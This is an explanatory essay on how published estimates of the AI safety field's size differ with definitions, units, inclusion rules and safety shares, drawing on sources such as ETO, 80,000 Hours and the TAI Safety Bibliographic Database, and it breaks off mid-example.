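# What Counts as AI Safety Work When Estimating the Size of the Field

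## What goes into an estimate of the field's size

AI safety, loosely defined, is work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes technical research, such as finding out why a model gives dangerous advice, and policy work, such as drafting rules for the companies that build the models. Donors, lawmakers and people choosing careers often want to know how much of this work is being done, but published estimates differ enormously, largely because their authors counted different things.

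One estimate, from September 2025, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). An FTE is one person's full working time, so two people working half time count as one. The figure also appears elsewhere, for example in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. *The state of global AI safety research*, from a Georgetown University data project called the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts articles instead and puts the number of AI safety articles released between 2017 and 2022 at about 30,000.

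Most of the 30,000 articles probably come from researchers outside the headcount of 1,100. The articles appeared over six years, so those 1,100 people would have had to publish 5,000 a year, or about four and a half each, and some 500 of them work on policy, governance and advocacy, not technical research. Most papers also have several authors, so each person would have had to work on even more of them. In the country and organization tables of ETO's *AI safety*, which cover 2019 to 2024, the most prolific institutions are large universities, with Carnegie Mellon at 646 articles and Tsinghua at 588, which also suggests that the headcount missed many of the researchers.

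The two figures differ in unit, source and definition. The headcount measures working time in a single year, while ETO's figure adds up six years of publications. The headcount covers organizations that present themselves as AI safety organizations, whereas ETO searched scholarly articles with English titles or abstracts. 80,000 Hours describes the 1,100 as people working on existential risks from AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the update that followed a year later, says that ETO uses "a very broad definition".

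### Terms that mark the boundaries

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples involving AI are people losing control of highly capable systems, or a small group using such systems to take lasting power over everyone else. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI Security Institute, says that researchers worried about extinction took up the term "AI safety" around 2015. The essay describes this as partly a bid for legitimacy, because the term also covered more ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Some of the same community later began to use the term "existential safety" to restore the narrower meaning.

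The essay also describes a researcher who recently claimed to "just do alignment", as opposed to the "crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. The anecdote is small, but it matters for anyone who plans to estimate the field's size by asking people whether they work on AI safety, because their answers can change while their work stays the same.

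Responsible AI is work on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability in AI systems, usually ones already in use. A count of work on existential risk leaves out most of it. ETO's rule includes much of it, such as research on biased systems and on explaining a system's outputs, but excludes most privacy research.

Capabilities research extends or improves what AI systems can do. Even a generous count of safety work has to exclude it, or the count would include all AI research. ETO gives the example of an article on a new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a model. The variant might well make systems more accurate, and accuracy can affect whether a system fails, but ETO would probably exclude the article because its connection to safety is too indirect.

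### The five parts of an estimate

Anyone who estimates the size of the field has to settle five things, whether or not they write them down: the population to search, the unit, the inclusion rule, the share of each item to credit to safety, and how to add up the results. The calculation itself is short:

total = sum over all included items of (size of the item × safety share of the item)

An item may be an organization, a person, a paper or a grant. Its size is its quantity in the chosen unit, and its safety share is a number between 0 and 1.

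The **population** is the set of things the estimator looks through. ETO searched a database of 260 million scholarly articles, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research on the topic*. ETO warns that the database misses articles published only in Chinese and research that was never made public, which is a real gap in a field where companies do much of the work. An item outside the population isn't counted, even if it clearly satisfies the rule. 80,000 Hours thinks the figure of 1,100 is probably too low for this reason, since it covers only organizations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It puts the number of people focused on the most important risks at "a few thousand".

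An estimate of the field's size depends on its unit, and there is no known rate for converting between people, FTEs, papers and dollars. It also depends on the period covered. ETO has published six-year totals of about 30,000 safety articles (2017–2022) and 45,000 (2018–2023), and its newest table implies roughly 56,000 for 2019–2024, since 11,829 articles with American authors make up 21% of the total. These periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added. The choice of unit also affects how much the field appears to have grown. By ETO's figures, the yearly number of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but safety stayed at about 2% of AI research because the rest of AI research was growing too.

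The **inclusion rule** determines which items in the population count. An estimator can apply it to organizations, people or papers, and can base it on what the work is about, why people do it or where they do it. ETO applied its rule to papers, using a machine-learning model that imitates the judgments of ETO staff. ETO says the model includes some papers that do not belong.

**Safety share.** Many items are only partly about safety. ETO counts an article in full if safety is its main subject, and not at all if it only adds a short assessment of social impact to work on something else. Estimates of money tend to need fractions. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, counts only the AI safety part of what each funder gives. For Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, that part was about $400 million in 2025, based on public grants, compared with reported total giving of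 around $1 billion. Counting all of its giving would produce a figure about two and a half times as high.

The same money or the same person can be counted twice when the entries are added up. The bulletin's author notes that some funding may repeat between rows, as when Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants, but does not expect this to change the overall picture much. Errors in the share of each entry counted as safety work also affect the total. Random errors partly cancel over a long list, but if every share is a fifth too high, the total is also a fifth too high.

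### A small invented field

Suppose a field contains three specialist laboratories, each with 20 FTEs who work only on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, for a total of 60. It also contains an institute with 100 full-time staff, who spend 25% of their working time on the same subject, 30% on responsible AI, and the rest on work that nobody would call AI safety. The estimate of the field's size depends on how the estimator counts the institute's staff.

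| Ruling on the institute | FTEs it adds | Total for the field |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave it out, because safety is not its main business | 0 | 60 |
| Include it, with a safety share of 25% | 25 | 85 |
| Include it, and count responsible AI as safety too (55%) | 55 | 115 |
| Include it, and credit all its staff | 100 | 160 |

The same people hold the same jobs in every row. The estimate rises from 60 to 85 only because the inclusion rule changes. It rises from 85 to 160 only because the share changes, since both estimators include the institute but disagree about how much of it to credit. The third row uses a different definition of safety, which affects only the share because the institute was already included. A definition can therefore affect both which organizations count and how much of each one counts.

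Uncertainty about the exact share changes the total less than the choice between leaving the institute out and counting all of it. An estimator who knows only that the share is between 15% and 35% will report a total between 75 and 95.

An estimate also depends on whether it counts people or full-time equivalents (FTEs). If 25 of the institute's 100 members work on AI catastrophes full time, both counts give 25. If all 100 spend a quarter of their working week on the subject, the FTE count is still 25, but a headcount of everyone who does some safety work gives 100.

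### Who uses the figures, and for what

Funders want to know how much money the field already receives. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) put philanthropy for climate risk at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024, which implies roughly $450–750 million for AI. The comparison leaves out company and government spending, which is reasonable when judging whether there is room for another donor but would be a serious omission when estimating society's total spending. It also dates quickly, since Coefficient Giving staff expect, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, about $1 billion in AI grantmaking in 2026 from their main funding partner alone. Measured against the same climate figures, that source alone would bring the ratio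 down to between 9 and 15.

A career adviser wants to know how much one more person would add. That depends on how many people already do comparable work, whoever employs them, so 80,000 Hours prefers its own looser estimate of a few thousand to the figure of 1,100. It compares that estimate with the 3,000–4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The comparison is not quite fair, because the figures for those two organizations cover all staff, while the AI figure covers only people who focus on particular risks. The AI safety field is probably still smaller than the environmental or health field, since many other organizations work on those problems, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

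Policy arguments usually depend on the proportion of AI work that goes to safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, and calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The difference between these figures does not measure a shortfall, because the first is a share of papers and the second a share of money. The problems that third is meant to address also include bias and the values of the many populations that AI will affect, so counting only existential-risk work would be the wrong way for a government to check its budget against the proposal.

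A proportion and a raw count from the same data can also lead readers toward opposite conclusions. Semafor reported ETO's 2% as a sign that there was more talk about safety than research on it. The same article added that 30,000 papers "sounds significant" for such a young technology, a point in favor of those who think the worry is overdone. Decisions about where the field ends also affect more than its estimated size. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers the public regards as experts and who takes part in political discussion of the subject.

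Critics of AI companies need a count of each company's safety staff, which the companies do not publish. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column that first ran at Bloomberg, reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. It counted broadly, including temporary fellows and even outsiders who report flaws for a bounty, though a search of public profiles will have missed some staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but gave no figures of their own.

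Anthropic objected that safety work is spread across all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". This is a dispute about the formula's share, the fraction of working time that counts as safety work. Outsiders have no good way to settle it, and it matters a lot to the estimate because the companies are so large. For 11,000 people, each percentage point of working time comes to 110 FTEs, a tenth of the field's entire 2025 headcount.

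## Choosing a narrow or a broad definition

Anthropic and its critics could agree on how its employees spend their time and still disagree about how much of that time goes to safety, because people define safety differently. A narrow definition counts only work on catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, while a broad one counts work on any harm from AI systems, including bias, loss of privacy and ordinary unreliability. Many published definitions fall between the two. They differ in how serious a harm has to be, but also in which kinds of AI system and which kinds of work they cover, so a definition that looks broader can exclude work that a narrower one includes.

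### Published definitions, from narrow to broad

The most extreme usage concerns safe systems rather than safety work. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The author sets the standard this low because they doubt that present methods could meet even that. Counting safety work by this standard would leave out nearly all work that makes current products less harmful.

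The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is also narrow, but an estimator could apply it to individual projects. It covers analysis of how AI is most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and of the research that could prevent one. It also covers technical work that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels, such as giving AI systems goals that do not reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks. Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs, counts only to the extent that it helps researchers judge whether a system could cause such a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations.

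The institute also does not automatically count work on keeping self-driving cars from colliding, keeping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, or making AI systems more competent in general. Any of these can still qualify if researchers do it under a "coherent plan" for applying the results to existential risk, so an estimator cannot classify a self-driving study by its subject alone. The definition also covers only research, so it would exclude many of the roughly 500 policy, governance and advocacy staff in the headcount of 1,100, even those whose only aim is preventing extinction.

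*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses a lower threshold of harm. It covers research on "safe AI development", defined as "developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". An attack that killed thousands of people would be large enough, although it would not threaten humanity's future. The research must also concern how developers build the systems, so the study leaves out fixes to models already in use, technical support for governance (such as making dangerous models harder to steal), and the use of AI to strengthen society's defenses. Delaney and colleagues consider this work potentially valuable and exclude it only because it was outside the scope of their study, but an estimate of the whole field that used their definition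 would omit it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest international assessment, uses a different scope. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It discusses eight: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs, and risks to human autonomy. Several of these are far from catastrophic in most cases. The scope includes a chatbot that makes up facts but excludes the vision system of a self-driving car, which does only one job.

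The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio writes in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel. That panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, among them human rights, democracy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). So Bengio's team narrowed its scope partly to divide the labor, not because it had decided that privacy was no longer a safety problem. An estimator who copied the scope of each edition would find that the field shrank between 2025 and 2026 even if every researcher kept doing the same work. The same caution applies to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which leaves out military uses of AI but describes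 them as an important part of AI safety governance.

ETO's definition sets no minimum severity of harm. It covers research to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, where they may encounter unfamiliar data or malicious users. Besides robustness and alignment, it includes monitoring AI systems, training their users, and research on systems that can cooperate with people. Where developers do not state what a system is for, ETO assumes that they do not want it to do anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, so illegal discrimination by a credit-scoring system counts as a failure. ETO's wording is a poor fit for research on systems whose purpose is harmful, such as work on limiting a surveillance system that functions exactly as its owner intends.

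ETO calls its definition "broad by design", but it is broader in the harms it covers than in the kinds of work. Side effects must follow directly from a deployed system, so ETO leaves out an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilize certain types of government. Public-policy research is less likely to qualify, even when it discusses AI safety, because it usually tries to change other people's incentives rather than make systems safer itself. ETO also excludes research agendas, but the Future of Life Institute explicitly includes papers that set out technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce existential risk. A research agenda for preventing human extinction can therefore count under the Institute's narrow definition but not under ETO's broad one.

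### The argument for including every harm

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest of these definitions in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This includes work on hate speech, misinformation, the energy used to train models, and harm to the workers who prepare the data. The definition leaves out work that mainly concerns justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or new forms of political representation that AI might make possible, because such work has goals other than reducing harm.

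Researchers and institutes tend to define AI safety as covering harm or unintended behavior in general. Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin by arguing that, in practice, many of them treat research on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal or as part of another field. They attribute this mismatch between definition and practice to two trends.

One trend is to identify AI safety with catastrophic risks from future systems. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, gives as its main reason for existing that powerful misaligned AI may pose the greatest risk civilization has ever faced. The other trend is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and tries to reduce them. A definition based on engineering methods would exclude some of the work that people worried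 about extinction care about most, such as proposals to license the largest models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose among the three concepts by considering what a definition of AI safety is for. They conclude that it should explain why the field's central projects belong together and help reduce the harm that AI does.

On explanation, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Much of it, including interpretability and adversarial robustness (a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs designed to make it fail), has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and a definition that separated the two problems would hide their shared cause. A definition wider than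 theirs would include projects that do not aim to reduce harm, so the field would no longer have a common aim.

For the practical purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and officials consult experts on the same basis. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the others rule out some useful projects before comparing them. They add that a focus on future catastrophes rewards researchers for how they frame their work. If two teams ran much the same experiment, only the team that connected its results to future systems would get credit for safety research.

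Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority in such a broad field. They say the field would still put this work first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it does not. They conclude that research on catastrophic risk and research on other harms should appear at the same venues, that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should be open to projects that never mention existential risk.

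The practical half of the argument is weaker than it looks. The unrestricted community does better largely because the thought experiment assumes that it ranks projects well. Real funders have no reliable way to compare a bias audit with a test for deceptive behavior, and people who specialize in one problem may judge projects on it better than people who try to compare everything. More importantly for an estimator, Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not consider measurement among the purposes of a definition. The best definition for deciding whom to invite to a conference may be a bad one for counting the people who work on a given problem.

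### The case for a narrow definition

A category that covers every harm cannot show whether catastrophic risk is neglected. Suppose a field has 1,000 full-time equivalents, 100 of them working on catastrophic risk. Five years later it has 3,000, still with 100 on catastrophic risk. The total has tripled, while the share working on catastrophic risk has fallen from 10% to about 3%. A donor who sees only the total would conclude that catastrophic risk is getting much more attention, when it is getting the same amount as before.

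The IAPS study used a narrower definition and divided the 80 company papers that met it into 11 categories, which revealed gaps in the research. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other, and only one on building small demonstrations of deceptive AI so that researchers can test remedies on them. They did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to do either, which is useful for a funder to know. A total alone would have hidden these gaps, even with the narrower definition.

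The neglect argument is therefore a better reason to report catastrophic risk separately than to leave everything else out. An estimator can publish a broad total with a separate figure for catastrophic risk, though that figure still requires a narrow definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. Most of their reasons do not apply to a separate figure, because it does not exclude anyone from a conference or a government hearing.

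The closest thing to a published reply to their paper is *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Fearnley and Habli of the University of York. They mention the Safety Conception as one of several attempts to define the field but do not defend a definition of their own. In safety science, the study of hazards in engineered systems, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli say that people who discuss AI have extended the word "safety" to milder harms, such as damage to users' emotional wellbeing, and to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk. On their account, then, supporters of a narrow definition cannot claim that theirs is what "safety" originally meant, because the original meaning fits the self-driving car better than it fits existential risk.

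Fearnley and Habli credit the wider meaning with encouraging developers to look for more of the ways a system could do harm, and to specify which harms they claim to have dealt with. They also report complaints that the term is overloaded. The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the wider meaning to making the American workplace-safety agency also responsible for job discrimination and for retraining laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli warn that the concept will have no practical use if everything is a safety issue.

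Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer that their definition excludes some things, but its boundary is hard to apply because people can describe almost any objection to a technology as a harm. For example, they write that research on private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety, and later that questions about power and legitimacy often fall outside it. Two careful estimators could disagree about whether to count a paper on how AI companies gain political influence.

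### People who share a narrow aim also disagree

A narrow definition also leaves plenty of room for disagreement. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they help prevent outcomes at least as bad as human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Interpretability and research on holding AI systems and their makers accountable each received 8 out of 10, and fairness received 6. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions and learning people's preferences each received 1.

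Fairness scored well because Critch expects research to prevent a catastrophe by showing that something is possible, which he thinks makes it easier for governments to demand it of technology companies. Fairness research meets a demand that the public already makes, and so helps to establish that society can regulate AI at all. Robustness scored poorly because Critch thinks that researchers in the area seldom reflect on how the technology they help build will affect society, and because he expects progress mainly to let companies release products sooner.

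The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in the comments on Critch's post. He expected better robustness research to make released systems somewhat more reliable, because companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, when they decide whether to release a system. Critch answered that reliability dominates the decision, so companies release a system once it is reliable enough, and better research only makes that happen sooner. On alignment, Christiano argued that if developers can control what their systems try to do, there is less risk of highly capable AI doing things that nobody wants. Critch replied that systems which serve their own users more faithfully could increase competition and political instability, and that he thought the largest share of existential risk came from problems other than systems misaligned with their users or creators.

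Such differences could greatly change a narrow count. Of the 80 papers in the IAPS study, 41 are about improving human feedback or robustness, areas close to those Critch scored 1 out of 10. The categories do not match exactly, and Critch scored how much research helps, not whether it belongs to a field. But an estimator who shared his views and counted only work likely to reduce existential risk could reasonably leave out about half of the 80 papers, and might add fairness research that Delaney and colleagues never considered.

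Critch nevertheless thinks that "AI safety" should keep its ordinary meaning, which includes self-driving cars, and that people who mean existential safety should use that term. This is good advice for estimators, because a figure labeled "existential safety" or "large-scale misuse and accidents" is much harder to misread than one labeled "AI safety", whatever the estimator included.

### Six projects under five definitions

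The table below applies five of the definitions to the same projects. "Existential safety" is the Future of Life Institute's definition, "safe development" comes from Delaney and colleagues, and "emerging risks" is the scope of the 2026 international report. "Intended functions" is ETO's definition, and "any harm" is the Safety Conception. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The jailbreak defense in the table is meant to stop a chatbot from helping people make weapons. Scheming means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.

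ETO says whether work on political stability counts as AI safety and, for most cases, whether work on privacy methods does. The Future of Life Institute says whether work on self-driving cars counts. Most of the other entries are interpretations of the wording, and another reader might change one or two. "Not by itself" means that the project needs a plan connecting it to existential risk. The paper on political stability is the hardest to place. It meets the institute's definition only if it treats instability as a route to existential catastrophe, and falls within the international report's scope only if it deals with a listed risk such as manipulation.

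| Project | Existential safety | Safe development | Emerging risks | Intended functions | Any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a hiring system for racial bias | Not by itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defense against jailbreaks | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for scheming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability study of self-driving cars | Not by itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
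| Paper warning that AI could destabilize governments | Depends | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Method for training models without exposing private data | Not by itself | No | No | Usually no | Yes |
| **Projects that clearly count** | **1** | **2** | **2** | **4** | **6** |

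## Judging work by its purpose or by its content

Two estimators can agree on a definition of AI safety and still disagree about which work meets it. Suppose both count only work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. A photo-software company publishes a paper on a method that makes image-recognition systems harder to fool with altered pictures. One estimator counts the paper because the method could also make more dangerous systems harder to manipulate. The other leaves it out because the company only wanted better photo software.

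A word or two in a published definition often determines whether an estimator who uses it judges work by its purpose or by its content. The Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?* covers projects "aimed at" reducing harm, so a project's purpose decides whether it counts, while ETO classifies an article by its subject.

### Four tests

A **purpose test** counts work as safety work based on why people do it. Evidence of motive can come from a paper's introduction, a grant application or an interview, but none of these is fully reliable, because researchers may exaggerate an interest in safety when a funder wants it and hide it when reviewers would find it odd. The estimator also has to decide whose motive counts, since a researcher may do the work because she enjoys the mathematics while her employer pays for it to prevent a catastrophe. The test wrongly includes sincere work that has no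 bearing on safety and leaves out useful results from people with other aims. Its main advantage is that motive helps to predict what people will do next. Someone who studies robustness out of concern about catastrophes will probably change subject if robustness turns out not to matter for them, while someone who wants to improve photo software probably won't.

A **content test** counts work by what it studies or produces, whatever the motive. Estimators can apply it using only the work itself, so they can check each other's decisions and use software to classify a very large number of articles. They still have to decide which subjects qualify. ETO wrote its own definition because it found no widely accepted standard and no single category for AI safety in the main research repositories. A content test tends to include too much, since much ordinary engineering makes AI systems more reliable.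 It can also miss work whose relevance is hard to see in the text, such as a paper on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) that its author intended as groundwork for controlling very capable systems.

An **affiliation test** counts people or papers because they come from an organization regarded as a safety organization. It takes the least work of the four, since it requires only a list of organizations and their staff pages or publications. The headcount of 1,100 relies largely on this test. It wrongly includes product research at companies with a reputation for safety, and it leaves out a university student who works alone on a safety problem. Whoever draws up the list also still has to judge each organization by its aims or its output.

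To apply the **counterfactual test**, an estimator judges whether the work would exist if nobody cared about safety. The estimator can look for commercial demand, similar work by people with no interest in safety, or a funder who would have paid anyway, but the answer is always partly a guess. The estimator also has to specify which kind of safety the test refers to. A carmaker doesn't want its cars to kill anyone, so its reliability research might not exist if nobody cared about safety of any kind, but it would still exist if people had merely never worried about human extinction.

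This test wrongly includes any work that exists because people were worried about AI, even capabilities research at a company founded out of that worry. It also leaves out safety work that has become popular for other reasons. If a problem once studied only by specialists worried about AI becomes commercially important, work on it starts to fail the test, and the field appears to shrink while its ideas are spreading.

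### A database that uses all four

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) lists research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors assess organizations and to give later reviewers of the field a starting point. The first version held about 930 items. Some 360 of them were papers, books and similar works from 2016–2020 by organizations with a significant safety focus, the only category they tried to cover almost completely.

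Their first criterion is that a paper must be "directly motivated by, and substantively inform" the challenge of ensuring good outcomes from TAI, though it need not mention TAI. They exclude a paper if it would probably have been written without any concern about TAI safety, so the criterion combines purpose, content and the counterfactual. They admit that judging motivation is subjective but see no good alternative. Requiring an explicit mention of TAI would penalize authors who leave it out for appearances' sake, and dropping the motive requirement would include every paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

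The second criterion requires substantial content on safety, not only on capabilities. Riedel and Deibel generally exclude articles on self-driving cars and include articles on the foundations of decision theory for AGI. The remaining criteria require that the work be written for researchers and meet a low threshold of seriousness, though it need not be peer-reviewed.

In their analysis, Riedel and Deibel restrict most of their figures to papers connected with 17 named organizations, because they could ask those organizations for lists of publications and had no comparable way to find other papers. This restriction affects the trend as well as the total. In conventional formats such as journal articles and preprints, the database has 73 technical safety papers from the named organizations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a fall of almost a third. When papers from all other organizations are included,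 the figures are 92 and 82, a fall of about a tenth. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop and warn that their 2020 data are probably incomplete. Their coverage of other organizations is also patchy, so the true effect of the restriction could be larger or smaller.

### The argument over borderline papers

In a December 2020 comment on the database, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that its selection favored well-known organizations. He compared two papers from the same year whose first author was Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student. Both concern image classifiers that make mistakes on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures. The database included one, AugMix, but left out the other, which had four times as many citations. According to Steinhardt, the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind, one of the 17 organizations. He thought this kind of bias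 hurt junior researchers most.

Riedel accepted part of the criticism. Riedel replied that the bias was toward safety organizations, not large ones, and that small organizations may even have had an advantage because they answered emails more often. But Riedel agreed it was unfair that Riedel and Deibel had no easy way to track individual researchers outside these organizations. Riedel called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and said that on a fresh look they would probably not qualify, because the work would still happen if nobody were motivated by the safety of TAI. Riedel added the missing papers for the time being but expected to drop them at the next review.

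Steinhardt then pointed out that the same reasoning would exclude much of what the database already contained. He had also named papers by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen on verification, which here means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. If those did not belong, he said, neither did about half of the DeepMind papers, which covered almost the same topics and in some cases built on Wong's. Riedel agreed that most of those should be removed too. This answered the charge of favoritism, since the strict rule would apply to everyone, but it also meant that the published database still included papers the rule would exclude.

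They disagreed more deeply about the counterfactual test. Steinhardt granted that papers similar to Hendrycks's would probably have appeared within about three years, but he thought it unreasonable to require a paper to be that hard to replace. He thought most of the papers from DeepMind and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at Berkeley, would also fail the test. He seems right, because in an active field someone else would eventually produce most results. A strict counterfactual test therefore excludes nearly everything, including work by people who focus almost entirely on AI catastrophes.

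Steinhardt also warned that a focus on motivation could itself favor certain organizations, because outsiders who can't see a motive will judge it by the name of the institution. Riedel answered that "motivated" meant the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety later, not that the author was altruistic. This reading is much closer to a content test than the written criterion suggests, and it would classify some papers differently, because someone with no interest in advanced AI can choose a topic that turns out to be very useful for making it safe.

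Steinhardt tested the idea by imagining that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its work on alignment, wrote papers on verification that attracted little academic interest. He expected those papers to get into the database easily, while the work of Wong and others, which had started a productive line of research on the same problem, might not. Riedel thought this possible, partly because MIRI would explain the connection to TAI in its papers. Riedel conceded that such an explanation might make the connection seem stronger to a non-expert than it was, and preferred to resolve such inconsistencies by excluding all the papers concerned, including MIRI's.

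Steinhardt proposed including at least the early papers that opened up an important line of work, such as the first ones on adversarial examples. Riedel liked the idea but lacked the expertise to recognize those papers, and did not have time to ask people who could because the database was a side project. The database emphasized motive partly because judging the quality of papers, or including everything relevant to safety, would have made the workload unmanageable.

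The database's labels also let other researchers test how easily outsiders could reproduce such rulings. In *RAFT*, a set of text-classification tasks for language models, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) used the database's criteria as instructions. They gave crowd workers these instructions and 50 labeled examples, asked them to classify 100 other items, and took the most common of five workers' answers for each item. They scored the results with F1, a measure that falls when labelers miss items or wrongly accept them and reaches 1 when every label matches the database.

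The workers scored 0.61, compared with 0.34 for giving every item the most common label. It was their third-lowest score on the benchmark's 11 tasks. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, did slightly better, at 0.66. Alex and colleagues attribute the workers' low score to their lack of expertise in AI safety. But vague criteria could also explain it, and the compilers who assigned the labels were not AI safety specialists either, so the experiment can't show who was right when workers and compilers disagreed. A careful written rule and 50 examples were not enough to make the workers agree with the people who wrote the rule.

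An easier case appears in *tai safety research*, a copy of the labels posted on the website Hugging Face. It includes a paper on helping AI agents learn from images with less data. The paper's abstract mentions robustness to noise, but the database labels it as not TAI safety research. An estimator who searched abstracts for "robustness" would have wrongly included it.

### What research is "primarily aimed" at

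AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. Its 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart describe in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, defines AI safety research as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. The definition excludes any reduction in risk that better capabilities would bring anyway.

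The word "primarily" would matter a lot in a count because it turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. Suppose ten researchers each work full time on a project that is 40% about reducing risk and 60% about improving a product. The definition gives zero FTEs because none of the projects is primarily aimed at safety, while crediting each project's safety share would give four. If the proportions were reversed, the definition would give ten FTEs and crediting shares would give six. The definition therefore undercounts places where safety is a large secondary aim and overcounts places where it is narrowly the main aim.

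The survey's examples do not all fit its own definition. Work on making models easier to interpret counts only if its purpose is to improve safety and robustness, but the survey lists formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, without any such condition. It also lists policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI, though maximizing benefits isn't the same as minimizing risks. An estimator who went by the examples would therefore count different projects from one who went by the definition.

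Some respondents saw an extra example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. It made no significant difference to how much priority they thought safety research should have, and across both versions 70% wanted it to have more. Respondents were asked about priorities, not about how much safety research there was, so this result doesn't mean that an estimator can include or exclude bias research without consequence.

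*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), another survey of machine-learning researchers, defined AI safety by the content of the work, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions. A team that did this only to sell more software would count. The survey found that 68% wanted safety to have more priority, compared with 47% in the AI Impacts survey of 2016. The different definitions may explain the gap, as the paper notes, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because AI Impacts later found 70% with almost the same wording as in 2016.

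### Five researchers with the same project

Suppose five researchers work separately and full time for a year, and each develops the same defense against adversarial inputs. The estimator uses a narrow definition of safety.

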